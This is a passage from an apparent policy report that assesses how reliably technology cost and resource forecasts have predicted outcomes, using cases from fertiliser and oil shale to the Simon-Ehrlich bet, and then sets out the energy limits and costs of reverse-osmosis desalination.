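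*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a way round this that Sievert and colleagues proposed in 2024. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much they must be altered for each customer. They assigned the technology a range of learning rates from existing products with similar ratings. In tests on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. All three were already commercial products, though, and the method still requires a starting cost and a forecast of output.

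A cost forecast depends on what counts as experience as well as on the learning rate. In *The structure of technological learning*, forecasts for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, differ substantially even at the same learning rate. They depend on whether a manufacturer is assumed to learn from every electrolyser in the world or only from those of its own type or region, and on whether installation costs are assumed to fall at the same pace as the cost of the core machine.

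### Asking specialists for a number

In an expert elicitation, an interviewer asks specialists to estimate what a technology will cost in a given year, usually as a central estimate and a range. The specialists can consider laboratory results that are missing from cost records. For a technology with no market, their opinions are often the only basis for a cost forecast.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon compared expert estimates with forecasts from four statistical methods, which used either Wright's law or a time trend. They checked forecasts of 2019 costs made up to ten years earlier, for six energy technologies that had both expert estimates and real cost data.

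The comparison checked how often the true cost fell between each forecast's 5th and 95th percentiles, which should happen nine times out of ten. It fell within the statistical ranges much more often than within the experts' ranges, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, the Italian climate centre with which Verdolini is affiliated. The statistical medians were also closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies. The experts' main fault was overconfidence, and their forecasts for 2030 again have narrower ranges than the statistical ones.

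Nearly all the methods tended to overestimate costs. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts were higher than the real 2019 costs, so progress had been faster than either the experts or the past trends implied. Six technologies are a small sample, and they are not fully independent because all were energy technologies in the same decade. Meng and colleagues do not claim that statistical methods will always do better.

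Wind costs also fell faster than forecast. Within five years of a 2015 Berkeley Lab survey of wind experts, they had fallen far more than most of the experts expected. The follow-up survey, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021), found that experts now expected costs by 2050 to be half what they had predicted in 2015, so the earlier forecasts were probably based largely on the price at the time. Many cost projections in energy models are still too pessimistic about solar panels and batteries, according to *Clean technology cost projections*.

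This record is weaker evidence for waiting than it seems. Meng and colleagues suggest that costs fell faster than expected because of changes across the whole energy sector, driven partly by widespread government policies. The fast progress happened while governments were helping companies build the equipment, so it might not have happened if governments had waited.

Experts also underestimate costs. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Citing work by Richard Albright, they mention herding, shared information and vested interests as possible causes of bias. No single correction, such as cutting every expert's estimate by a third, would have worked for both wind and nuclear power.

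Experts were especially bad at predicting costs for early-stage technologies, according to the geothermal study. Elicitation is therefore least reliable for artificial photosynthesis, where forecasters have little other evidence.

### Polling experts about dates

A Delphi survey usually forecasts events instead of costs. Japan has run one about every five years since 1971, each covering roughly the next 30 years. Respondents estimate when, for example, a vaccine or a new kind of solar cell will be in practical use, then see a summary of everyone's answers and may revise their own. The median answer becomes the predicted year.

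*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how the country also checked its old surveys. In 2009, twelve panels of experts assessed the first five surveys, published between 1971 and 1992, which covered 4,320 topics in all. They judged about 70% of the topics to be at least partly realised. Topics in health, environment and safety did well, while those in energy and transport did badly. Technical difficulty was the most common obstacle overall, but in energy, transport and construction, cost was also a major obstacle and sometimes the most common one.

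The 70% figure does not measure whether the predictions came true on time. The panels did not compare predicted and actual dates, because the year in which something was "realised" is often hard to identify. A system that experts expected in 1983 and that appeared in 2005 would count as a success, as would one that achieved only part of what the topic described. On the other hand, the panels marked some topics from the 1992 survey as unrealised even though they were not due until after 2009.

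The assessment does show that Japanese experts were fairly good at naming things that would eventually exist in some form. That is useful for choosing research topics, but a government deciding whether to postpone emissions cuts needs to know when they will exist. The predicted dates for some topics also kept moving. In 1977, experts expected that by 1993 there would be a practical way to stop cancer from spreading. The 1992 survey gave 2007 or 2011, depending on the panel, and the 2009 survey gave 2023, still 14 years away, with general clinical use in 2032.

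A Delphi topic can also fail because the experts picked the wrong version of a good idea. The 1987 and 1992 surveys predicted that large solar cells made of amorphous silicon, a cheap, thin material, would turn more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. In 2009, the expert panels judged that nobody had achieved this. Solar power spread anyway, mostly using crystalline silicon. A climate plan that depended on solar power in general would have done much better than one that depended on that particular cell.

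The method is particularly weak at forecasting breakthroughs, because taking the median hides the views of the few people who see one coming. In the 1997 survey, experts expected cloning livestock from ordinary body cells to become possible in 2015. Scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, just after the experts had answered. Such surprises were common in biology. The panels found that 29 of the 46 life-science topics that the 1992 survey placed after 2010 were already at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy, only one or two topics were realised early.

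### What physics allows

Physical laws can rule out a forecast, which none of the other methods can do. Thermodynamics, for example, sets a minimum energy for separating salt from water that no invention can get below. An analyst can calculate such a minimum from only the starting materials, the product and the conditions, so the calculation works for devices that nobody has built.

The result is a limit, with no estimate of when technology will approach it. It is also a poor guide to cost, because getting close to a limit often requires larger equipment or purer materials. High-temperature superconductors, for example, were physically possible but still too expensive.

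Physical limits are most useful for correcting cost trends. Taken literally, Wright's law implies that cost falls towards zero as output keeps doubling. As an invented example, suppose a product costs $1.00, of which 40 cents pays for energy that physics makes unavoidable, and the rest falls by 20% with each doubling of output. After five doublings, the product costs 60 cents. An analyst who applied the 20% rate to the whole dollar would have predicted 33 cents. The higher the share of cost that comes from energy or raw materials, the more misleading the simple curve becomes. In the extreme case of coal, Farmer and Lafond found no long-term trend in the inflation-adjusted price over 150 years.

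### Scoring old predictions

Another approach is to collect old forecasts of every kind and count how many came true. This gives a base rate, which a ministry can use as a starting point before it examines any one technology.

Mullins (2018) assessed the accuracy of past forecasts for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. Analysts took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including NASA studies, UN reports and *The Limits to Growth*. Each forecast was for at least ten years ahead, and the analysts were able to check 435 of them. In most cases they counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

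About a third succeeded. The rates by field were:

| Field | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 19% |

The energy figure is based on only 32 forecasts, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 49%. There is therefore no good evidence that energy is harder to predict than technology in general.

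The forecasting method made a clearer difference. Forecasts from numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 38% for models, 30% for scenarios and 16% for expert judgement. This agrees with Meng and colleagues, who used different data and a different test. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, so the 16% may reflect the weaknesses of that report more than those of experts in general.

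Mullins's results do not show that expert judgement did better than guessing, although Mullins concludes that every method did. With a few outliers removed, experts scored 17%, below the study's estimate of 21% for random guesses. Mullins tested whether each method was worse than guessing and did not find strong enough evidence that any was, but this does not show that the methods were better.

Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often as ten-year forecasts (36% compared with 34%), but the scoring rule was more lenient for distant forecasts, allowing an error of nine years for a 30-year forecast and three years for a ten-year one. An earlier study by the same company, which looked only at technology, found long-term forecasts less accurate than shorter ones.

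Mullins also reports that events were as likely to arrive early as late. This finding covers only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical sample, because the other 187 had not come true and so had no arrival date. It therefore leaves out technologies that never arrive, which are the worst outcome for a government that has put off emissions cuts.

The RAND report was also an early Delphi survey, but it scored 16% to Japan's 70%. Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Mullins required roughly the right date, while the Japanese panels ignored dates and accepted partial success. The topics also differed, and some of RAND's predictions may have been worse, since only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in the statistical sample had come true at any date.

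Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967), perhaps the most famous set of predictions from the 1960s, did somewhat better. The analysts could check 32 of its forecasts, and 12 of those (38%) came true.

These success rates don't measure the probability of a breakthrough. Many of the forecasts that Mullins scored were about population or economic growth, and a forecast that a trend will continue is usually more likely to be right than a forecast that something will beat it. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked specifically at the "breakthrough technologies" picked by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. Only four had reached annual sales of more than $10 billion. Eight technologies that the magazine had not picked had also passed that mark, three of them with more than $100 billion. Sales are an imperfect measure, and recent picks had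 not had much time to grow. Funk argues that the magazine put too much weight on scientific advances as the source of new industries. Forecasters could easily make the same mistake with artificial photosynthesis, since most of the news about it so far has come from laboratories.

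## What became of predictions that technology would solve resource problems

People have predicted for well over a century that invention would ease shortages of food, energy or raw materials before the shortages did serious harm. A government that expects technology to make emissions cuts cheap is relying on a prediction of this kind. Optimists cite synthetic fertiliser and the mass famines that never came, while sceptics cite the synthetic fuels that the US government backed after the oil crises of the 1970s.

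### Fertiliser, wheat and solar panels

In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the world would soon be short of bread. The number of people who ate wheat had risen from about 370 million in 1870 to more than 500 million, and suitable land was limited. If that growth continued, wheat would be seriously short by 1931, according to *The Wheat Problem*, a review in *Nature* of the book Crookes based on his speech. He thought chemists could prevent the shortage by making fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. That September, *The Spectator* reported his estimate that Niagara Falls alone could supply the electricity for 12 million tons of nitrate a year.

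Chemists learned to do this with years to spare. In 1903 Kristian Birkeland and Sam Eyde developed a way to fix nitrogen with electric arcs, and Norwegian factories ran it on hydropower, much as Crookes had imagined. A better process soon overtook it. In 1909 Fritz Haber combined nitrogen with hydrogen over a catalyst to make ammonia, and Carl Bosch scaled the process up for the German company BASF, which opened the first plant in 1913. Fertiliser from this process now helps feed about half of the world's people. Making it also emits a lot of carbon dioxide, because most of the hydrogen comes from fossil fuels.

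But Haber and Bosch were not the main reason the world had enough wheat in 1931. Farmers had ploughed up large new areas of North America, Argentina and Australia, and few of them used synthetic fertiliser on wheat. The glut that year pushed prices to among the lowest on record. Crookes was right about what chemists could do, but the greatest benefit came decades after his deadline.

Seventy years after Crookes, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. There were terrible famines that decade, in countries such as Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but nothing on that scale. The forecasts "proved too stark as agricultural productivity rose", according to Mongabay's *Paul Ehrlich, Population Bomb ecologist, dies at 93* (2026). The rise became known as the Green Revolution. Norman Borlaug and other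 plant breeders had developed short, sturdy wheat that could hold a heavy head of grain without falling over, so farmers could use much more fertiliser. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

The new wheat was already in use when Ehrlich's book appeared in 1968. Borlaug had bred it in Mexico, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966. Optimists about food could therefore count on a working product that only had to spread, which is much safer than counting on a laboratory device.

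*Hits and Misses*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, reports that companies have also installed solar panels far faster than projected in even the normative scenarios of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The IEA creates these scenarios by starting from a climate goal and working out what the world would have to build to meet it. Panel prices also fell faster than the median forecast from Farmer and Lafond's trend, which was 15 cents per watt for 2030. Chinese factories were selling panels for roughly 10 cents per watt by 2024.

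Nuclear power, by contrast, has fallen short of all the IEA's normative scenarios since 2010. A normative scenario describes what a goal would require, and governments may not have tried to meet that goal, so the shortfall does not make the scenarios failed forecasts. The solar result is stronger evidence of forecasting error.

### Oil shale and cellulosic ethanol

In November 1973, a month into the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon announced Project Independence, a plan to end American oil imports by 1980. In *What Can History Teach Us*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) reproduce the graph that accompanied the plan and say that it had "little or no analytical basis". Imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

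Many people then hoped that oil shale would close the gap. Colorado, Utah and Wyoming have enormous deposits of this rock, whose solid organic material turns into oil when heated to about 500°C. In 1980 Exxon predicted that the United States could be producing 8 million barrels a day from shale by 2010. Congress set targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992 for all synthetic fuels, including oil from shale and coal, and created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to subsidise them.

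Then the price of oil fell. Exxon abandoned its main Colorado project in May 1982, and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation closed in 1986. One company, Unocal, kept a plant running until 1991. American production from oil shale was essentially zero in 2010, the year for which Exxon had expected 8 million barrels a day.

The United States did eventually stop depending on imports, but with a different technology. Companies learned to drill sideways through deep rock and crack it with high-pressure fluid, which releases oil that is already liquid. (The industry often calls this oil "shale oil", which is easily confused with oil shale.) In 2020, forty years after Nixon's deadline, the country exported more petroleum than it imported.

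Cellulosic ethanol is a more recent disappointment. Distillers normally make ethanol from the starch in maize. Making it from stalks, grass or wood would use cheap waste and leave the grain for food, but the cellulose in these materials is much harder than starch to break down into sugar. In 2006 President George W. Bush set a goal of making the process competitive within six years. A 2007 law required 16 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel in 2022.

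For 2022, the EPA required only 0.63 billion gallons, about 4% of the original figure. Nearly all of that was gas from landfills and farm waste, which the agency had decided in 2014 to count as cellulosic fuel. Ethanol contributed almost nothing. DuPont opened a large plant in Iowa in 2015 and gave it up two years later. Several other companies went bankrupt or stopped production, partly because grit in the bales of stalks and leaves damaged the machinery. The law required the EPA to lower the target whenever supply fell short, so it never guaranteed a market of the original size.

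### The Simon-Ehrlich wager

The most famous test of these ideas is a bet that Ehrlich made in 1980 with Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland. Simon believed that shortages eventually make resources cheaper than before, because higher prices lead people to use less, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle. Ehrlich expected a growing population to use up resources and drive prices higher. Simon challenged him to choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away (Pooley and Tupy, 2020, *Luck or Insight*).

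Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put $200 on each at September 1980 prices. Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less.

All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The cheque was in 1990 dollars, and ten years of inflation had turned the original $1,000 into about $1,580, so the real fall was about 36%, the figure that Pooley and Tupy give. Comparing the cheque with the unadjusted $1,000 would overstate the fall at 58%.

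Most of the fall came from tin and tungsten, which lost more than 60% of their value, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). Copper fell by around 20%. Nickel and chromium fell only slightly, and both would have been more expensive than in 1980 if the bet had ended a year earlier.

Tin became cheaper partly for the reasons Simon gave. Brazil opened rich new deposits, and packaging companies switched to aluminium and plastic. But tin had been expensive in 1980 partly because governments propped up its price under the International Tin Agreements. Wellmer and Kürsten (1992) show that the agreements kept the real price high until the council that ran them collapsed in 1985, halfway through Simon's bet with Ehrlich.

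Several researchers have since re-run the bet from other starting years to see whether Simon was lucky. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill*, tried every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The main re-runs disagree:

| Study | Method | Bets Ehrlich would have won |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 98 ten-year periods, adjusted for inflation | 61% |
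| Kiel and colleagues | 83 periods of 25 years, adjusted for inflation | 59% |
| Our World in Data | Each metal separately, by calendar decade | about half |
| Pooley and Tupy | 110 ten-year periods, measured against wages | 46% |
| Pooley and Tupy | The same, leaving out war years | 30% |

The period from 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich of the 98 ten-year periods that Kiel and colleagues tested, so Simon did choose a good time to bet. Ehrlich would have won in 61% of the periods, but that is weaker evidence for him than it looks. The periods overlap so much that they contain only about ten separate decades, and six wins out of ten could easily be chance.

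Pooley and Tupy get their result by dividing metal prices by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers. Pay has risen much faster than prices in general, so their method counts a metal as more abundant even if its real price stays the same. This is a reasonable measure of what workers can afford, but a poor measure of whether metals are getting scarcer. The original contract had a war clause, but Pooley and Tupy count the War on Terror as a war, which excludes much of the metals boom that came with China's growth in the 2000s.

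*Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) analyses Ehrlich's bet with Simon as an investment and concludes that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen the metals carefully. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later proposed a second bet on 15 environmental trends, which Simon declined. Researchers quoted in Bet On It's *Truth Serum* point out that one of these trends, fertile cropland per person, was almost bound to fall as the population grew.

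The long-run record supports Simon better than the bet does. Our World in Data found that real prices of the five metals are close to their 1900 levels, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Companies also find more ore when they have a reason to look for it. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, the world's known reserves of iron ore rose from 19 billion tonnes in 1950 to 140 billion tonnes in 2000, even though miners dug up almost twice the 1950 amount in those fifty years.

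This is good evidence against running out of these metals, but it offers little support for delaying emissions cuts. Delay saves money when abatement becomes much cheaper in the meantime. These metals became no cheaper in real terms over more than a century of better exploration, mining and smelting, because technology only offset growing demand and poorer ores.

### What the reviews of energy forecasts found

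A few researchers have looked back at large groups of forecasts. Craig and colleagues examined dozens of forecasts of US energy use in 2000 that the Department of Energy had collected in the 1970s. Actual use, a little over 100 exajoules (an exajoule is a million trillion joules), was at the very bottom of the forecasts' range. The last official forecast before the 1973 embargo was 201 exajoules, because it assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year.

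The forecasts were wrong mainly because they didn't anticipate how much more efficiently Americans would use energy after the oil shocks, and partly because economic growth slowed. Mistaken price assumptions can't fully explain the error. A 1979 forecast by Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices close to the real ones in 2000 and still overestimated energy use by more than 60%. Craig and colleagues cite a study by Sanstad and others that attributes the error to treating technological progress as independent of prices and policy. DICE still treats technological progress this way.

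In the 1970s, Amory Lovins argued for a "soft path" of efficiency and renewable energy. He predicted total American energy use in 2000 almost exactly but was badly wrong about the sources. His scenario had no nuclear power by then and far more renewable energy than the country actually used. Because an accurate total can hide errors like these, it is a poor basis for judging a forecast.

Forecasts that are accurate at first are sometimes right by luck. A 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future was about right on American energy use in 1980, but only because its growth rate was too low before the embargo and too high afterwards. Its estimate for 2000 was more than a third too high. Bloomberg News' *Over-Estimating the Short Term and Under-Estimating the Long Term* (2021) reports that a 1956 UN forecast of world electricity demand was only 7% too low for 1975 but almost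 49% too high for 2000.

Prices have been even harder to predict than quantities. Paltsev (2016), in *Energy Scenarios*, found that the IEA's 1994 forecast of world energy demand in 2010 was only 10% off. The agency's oil price forecasts, however, mostly followed the previous year's price. This is a problem for a finance ministry deciding whether to wait, because its decision depends on future costs.

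*Thirty-five years of long-run energy forecasting* (Hourcade and Nadaud, 2010) is the main review of predictions for individual energy sources. It compares the shares of energy from fossil fuels, nuclear power and renewables projected in 116 scenarios published over 36 years. Confidence in nuclear power and in a move away from fossil fuels declined after 1970. Optimism about renewables rose at first, declined in the 1980s and 1990s, and recovered slightly after the 1997 Kyoto agreement. In *Do We Have Any Clue Where Renewable Energy Is Heading*, Michael Levi called the review's chart of predictions for renewables in 2010 "pretty much random".

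*Two historical changes in the narrative of energy forecasts* (Ha-Duong, Nadaud and Jegard, 2016) extended the collection to 417 scenarios and examined their projections for thirty years ahead. In the late 1970s, the typical forecast was that nuclear power would provide more than 25% of the energy supply. Within about ten years, the forecast share fell below 5%, a decline that began before the Chernobyl accident. Two studies from the early 1970s, excluded from the sample, had projected 50%. In 2007, thirty years after the earliest forecasts in the sample, nuclear power supplied about 6% of the world's energy.

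The forecast share for fossil fuels rose from about 70% to 90% by 2000 and was back at 70% by 2014. Over the second half of that period, the typical forecast share for renewables rose from about 7% to more than 20%. Forecasts published within a few years of each other tended to differ much less than forecasts from different periods. Ha-Duong, Nadaud and Jegard think this reflects real changes in society. But it also means agreement among forecasters is weak evidence, because they read the same news and often share the same assumptions. In the 1990s, for example, most of them agreed that renewables would stay marginal.

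Complicated models did not help much either. Craig and colleagues describe how Will Keepin, a visiting scholar at an international research institute near Vienna, used a hand calculator to reproduce almost exactly the results of the institute's multimillion-dollar energy study. The study's conclusions about future energy supply followed directly from its assumptions.

### What the successes had in common

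People often solve a resource problem with something other than the technology they predicted. Crookes proposed making fertiliser with electricity from waterfalls, but manufacturers adopted Haber's catalytic process instead, and newly ploughed land made up the shortfall in wheat before 1931. Americans cut their oil imports with efficient cars and fracking rather than oil shale and cellulosic ethanol. The economist William Stanley Jevons warned in 1865 that Britain's economy would decline as its coal ran down, but oil later became an alternative. Solar panels and better wheat, however, did roughly what their supporters hoped.

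If the pattern holds for climate policy, it strengthens the case for spreading research money widely, but it is a poor reason for complacency. People who look only at solved problems will always find that a solution appeared. None appeared for the cod off Newfoundland, whose population collapsed around 1990 after decades of overfishing and never returned to its former size.

Mass-produced goods also seem to improve faster than large plants built on site. A solar factory makes millions of nearly identical panels, so a better method pays off quickly and a bad design costs little. Oil companies and ethanol producers had to risk hundreds of millions of dollars on each new plant, and most never built a second. Fracking fits the pattern even though wells are drilled on site, because companies made tens of thousands of them and learned from each one.

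The Haber-Bosch process is a clear exception. Ammonia plants are huge, yet engineers have cut the energy needed per tonne by more than two-thirds since 1913. But that took most of a century, and every country wanted the product. Solar and nuclear power also differ in many ways besides size, such as safety rules, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size. The pattern is probably real, but it is only a tendency. It should favour desalination membranes over nuclear fuel recycling plants.

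High prices and government policy drove many of the successes. During the First World War, a naval blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, and the government paid for a rapid expansion of Bosch's plants because it needed explosives. India guaranteed farmers a price for their wheat. In 2000, Germany began paying generously for solar electricity, which gave Chinese manufacturers a reason to build factories. Craig and colleagues report that efficiency standards in California reduced electricity demand enough for companies to cancel many planned power plants.

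Governments also backed the failures. Congress authorised tens of billions of dollars for synthetic fuels and put the cellulosic ethanol target into law. Support was most effective when it paid for more of something that already worked, such as Borlaug's wheat or solar panels. Engineers still had to solve basic problems with cellulosic ethanol, and a sales target was a poor way to fund that work. Artificial photosynthesis is at a similar stage.

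All four responses that Simon described begin when a resource becomes expensive, but nobody has to pay for using up the carbon budget unless a government makes them. The record for metals is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to emissions without a carbon price or an equivalent rule. A government that delays climate policy because it trusts Simon's argument also delays the price that would trigger those responses.

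### The selection problem and a usable base rate

Fertiliser, new wheat varieties and solar panels worked as predicted, while oil shale and cellulosic ethanol did not. These five cases do not show that 60% of such predictions succeed. Writers choose them because of how they turned out, and thousands of dull predictions on the same subjects have been forgotten.

Selective memory can greatly distort the apparent success rate of predictions, even when every case an author reports is accurate. Suppose experts make 1,000 predictions about new technology and 200 come true, a success rate of 20%. An optimistic author who remembers half of the successes and a tenth of the failures would count 100 successes and 80 failures, an apparent success rate of 56%. A sceptical author who remembers a tenth of the successes and half of the failures would count 20 successes and 400 failures, or about 5%.

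Failed forecasts are also hard to interpret because a warning can prompt people to prevent the predicted outcome. Craig and colleagues point out that a forecast that fails for this reason has succeeded in a more useful sense. Crookes may deserve some credit of this kind, since he was urging chemists to act. Ehrlich has a weaker claim because breeders had already developed the new wheat. In either case, the absence of famine does not prove that technology would have prevented it if no one had worried.

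The remedy is to choose the sample before looking at the results. Kiel and colleagues did this by using every possible starting year, and Mullins did something similar by taking forecasts from a fixed set of documents. Ha-Duong, Nadaud and Jegard tried to include every influential scenario they could find, although they acknowledge that this favours recent ones. Influential scenarios may also be unusually good or unusually bold. None of these researchers set out to count breakthroughs in resource technology, so any base rate for such breakthroughs has to come from related evidence.

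As a rough estimate, a metal seems to have about an even chance of being cheaper in real terms ten years from now. A named technology seems to have at most a one-in-three chance of reaching a stated level at about the stated time, based on Mullins's figures of 31% for energy forecasts and 37% for technology forecasts. The rate for breakthroughs should be lower, because they have to beat the trend. Nobody has shown how much lower, and the evidence is compatible with both 10% and 25%.

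In the earlier worked example, a ministry with a 3% discount rate needed a 38% chance of a breakthrough to justify waiting. Even a starting estimate of one in three is below that, so the ministry should cut emissions now unless it has specific evidence that the technology is more promising than most. At a 4.5% discount rate, it needs only a 5% chance, and the base rate is too uncertain to help much in deciding whether to wait.

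## How desalination works and how much cheaper it can get

Desalination is the easiest of the three technologies to forecast because physics sets the minimum energy it needs and thousands of working plants provide a record of costs. Both suggest that desalinated seawater will keep getting cheaper, but slowly.

Reverse osmosis and other membrane methods now account for more than 80% of the world's desalination capacity, according to the IEA's *Wired for water*. Most of the rest is in plants that boil seawater and condense the steam, which can take ten times as much energy. The last major plant of that kind in the Middle East and North Africa opened in 2018.

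### Inside a reverse-osmosis plant

Seawater enters the plant through a pipe on the seabed or through wells in the beach. Screens keep out fish and seaweed. Pretreatment then removes sand, algae and oil, usually with a series of filters and a chemical that makes fine particles clump together. If pretreatment is poor, dirt builds up on the membranes and blocks them.

A pump then pressurises the water to around 55 to 70 bar (one bar is roughly atmospheric pressure). This pressure has to overcome osmosis, the natural flow of fresh water through a membrane towards salty water. The pressure that just stops this flow is the osmotic pressure, and any extra pressure pushes water the other way, leaving the salt behind.

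The working layer of the membrane is a very thin film of polyamide, a relative of nylon. It has no open pores. Water dissolves into the film and diffuses across it far more easily than salt does, so the membrane holds back 99.6% to 99.8% of the salt. Patel, Ritt and colleagues (2020), in *The relative insignificance of advanced materials in enhancing the energy efficiency of desalination technologies*, give the flow of water through each square metre as

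J = A(ΔP − Δπ)

where A is the membrane's permeability, ΔP is the pressure applied and Δπ is the difference in osmotic pressure between the two sides.

Usually 35% to 50% of the seawater comes out fresh, a share engineers call the recovery. The rest leaves as brine at almost full pressure. In a modern plant, an energy recovery device lets this brine push directly against incoming seawater, so the pump does much less work. The plant then returns the brine to the sea, ideally through nozzles that dilute it quickly, and adds minerals to the fresh water so it doesn't corrode the pipes.

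### The energy floor

The osmotic pressure of ordinary seawater is about 27 bar. Pushing a cubic metre of water against 27 bar takes 2.7 million joules, or 0.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh). No method can separate a cubic metre of fresh water from the sea using less energy. If one could, an engineer could create energy from nothing by letting the fresh water flow back into the sea through a membrane and generating 0.75 kWh from the flow.

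That figure applies only to the first drop. As fresh water leaves, the remaining water gets saltier and its osmotic pressure rises. Once a share x of the water has gone, the pressure is about 27/(1 − x) bar, assuming that it rises in proportion to the salt. An ideal machine would raise its own pressure at exactly the same pace. Averaging over the whole process, up to a recovery of R, gives

ideal minimum = (0.75/R) × ln(1/(1 − R))

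in kWh per cubic metre of fresh water. At 50% recovery this is 1.04. Elimelech and Phillip (2011), in *The Future of Seawater Desalination*, put it at 1.06 for seawater with a typical salt content.

An ordinary plant can't reach this minimum even with perfect equipment, because it applies a single pressure from start to finish. That pressure has to match the osmotic pressure of the brine at the end, when it is highest:

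single-stage minimum = 0.75/(1 − R)

At 50% water recovery, the result is 1.5 kWh per cubic metre of fresh water, assuming all the energy used to pressurise the brine is recovered. If none were recovered, the pump would use another 1.5 kWh on the cubic metre that leaves as brine, doubling the total to 3 kWh.

Lower recovery saves energy because the brine gets less salty. At 40% recovery, the single-stage minimum is 1.25 kWh per cubic metre. But the plant must take in and clean 2.5 cubic metres of seawater for each cubic metre it sells, instead of 2 at 50% recovery. Adding a second stage at a higher pressure also saves energy. At 50% recovery, the best two-stage design needs about 1.24 kWh, which saves less than a cent per cubic metre if electricity costs 3 cents per kWh. The extra pumps may well cost more than that.

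### How close the best plants are

In the 1970s, reverse-osmosis plants used 7 to 9 kWh per cubic metre. Better pumps and energy recovery later cut this to between 2.5 and 3.5 kWh, according to Water & Wastes Digest's *A Defense of Desal*. This saved about 5 kWh per cubic metre, and a good plant now uses at most 2 kWh more than the ideal minimum.

Patel and colleagues calculate that the membrane step needs 1.92 kWh with current membranes, typical seawater and 50% recovery. The other steps, mainly intake, pretreatment and pumping the fresh water away, bring the total for an efficient plant to about 3 kWh. Many plants use more, and the IEA gives a range of 2.5 to 6 kWh for the whole process.

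Several plants have recently reported much lower figures. In February 2025 a plant on Gran Canaria used 1.794 kWh per cubic metre, according to Guinness World Records' *Lowest energy consumption for a water desalination plant*. In *DESALRO® 2.0 recognized by Guinness World Records in desalination energy efficiency*, Danfoss describes a plant for which it supplied the pumps, housed in shipping containers and producing 2,500 cubic metres a day. Its designers chose piston pumps, which stay efficient as the flow changes, and laid out the pipes to lose as little pressure as possible. The parts are all commercially available, so other plants should be able to copy the design.

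The Saudi records are harder to interpret. Guinness World Records' *Lowest energy consumption for a reverse osmosis water separation step* credits a plant at Shuaibah with 1.7 kWh in April 2025, but as the title indicates, the record covers only one step of the process. Menon, in *Saudi Arabia sets new world record for lowest desalination energy use*, treats 1.7 kWh as an improvement on the 2.34 kWh that the Saudi Water Authority announced for the plant. But the Authority announced that figure in May 2025, a month after the date Guinness gives for the lower one, so the higher figure probably covers more of the plant.

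In April 2026 the authority announced 1.55 kWh for a plant at Yanbu. The Red Sea is saltier than most seas, at about 40 grams per litre, which raises the single-stage minimum at 50% recovery to roughly 1.7 kWh. A single-stage plant could reach 1.55 kWh only with perfect pumps and membranes and a recovery below 45%. Either the Yanbu plant has an unusual design or the figure excludes some of the electricity it uses, possibly the part supplied by solar panels. The authority listed "partial integration with solar power" among its reasons for low energy use at Shuaibah, although solar panels don't reduce the amount of electricity a plant needs.

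### What a perfect plant would save

Cutting energy use from 3 kWh to 1.04 kWh per cubic metre would save 1.96 kWh. That saving is worth about 6 cents if electricity costs 3 cents per kWh, which is about what the cheapest solar farms charge.

Six cents is about a sixth of the price of a cubic metre of water from the Hassyan plant in Dubai. ACWA Power, a Saudi developer, is building the plant for the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) and will sell the water for 36.5 cents per cubic metre. The investment is $914 million, according to Zawya's *ACWA Power is preferred bidder for Dubai's Hassyan IWP project*. Arab News' *World-record tariff rate helps ACWA Power win contract* gives the capacity as 818,280 cubic metres a day, so each cubic metre of daily capacity costs about $1,120.

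The companies have not published a breakdown of the price. The estimate below assumes 5% financing over 30 years, a plant running 95% of the time, and 3 kWh of electricity at 3 cents.

| Part of the price | Cents per cubic metre |
|---|---|
| Building and financing the plant | 21 |
| Electricity | 9 |
| Everything else, including staff, chemicals, new membranes and profit | 6.5 |

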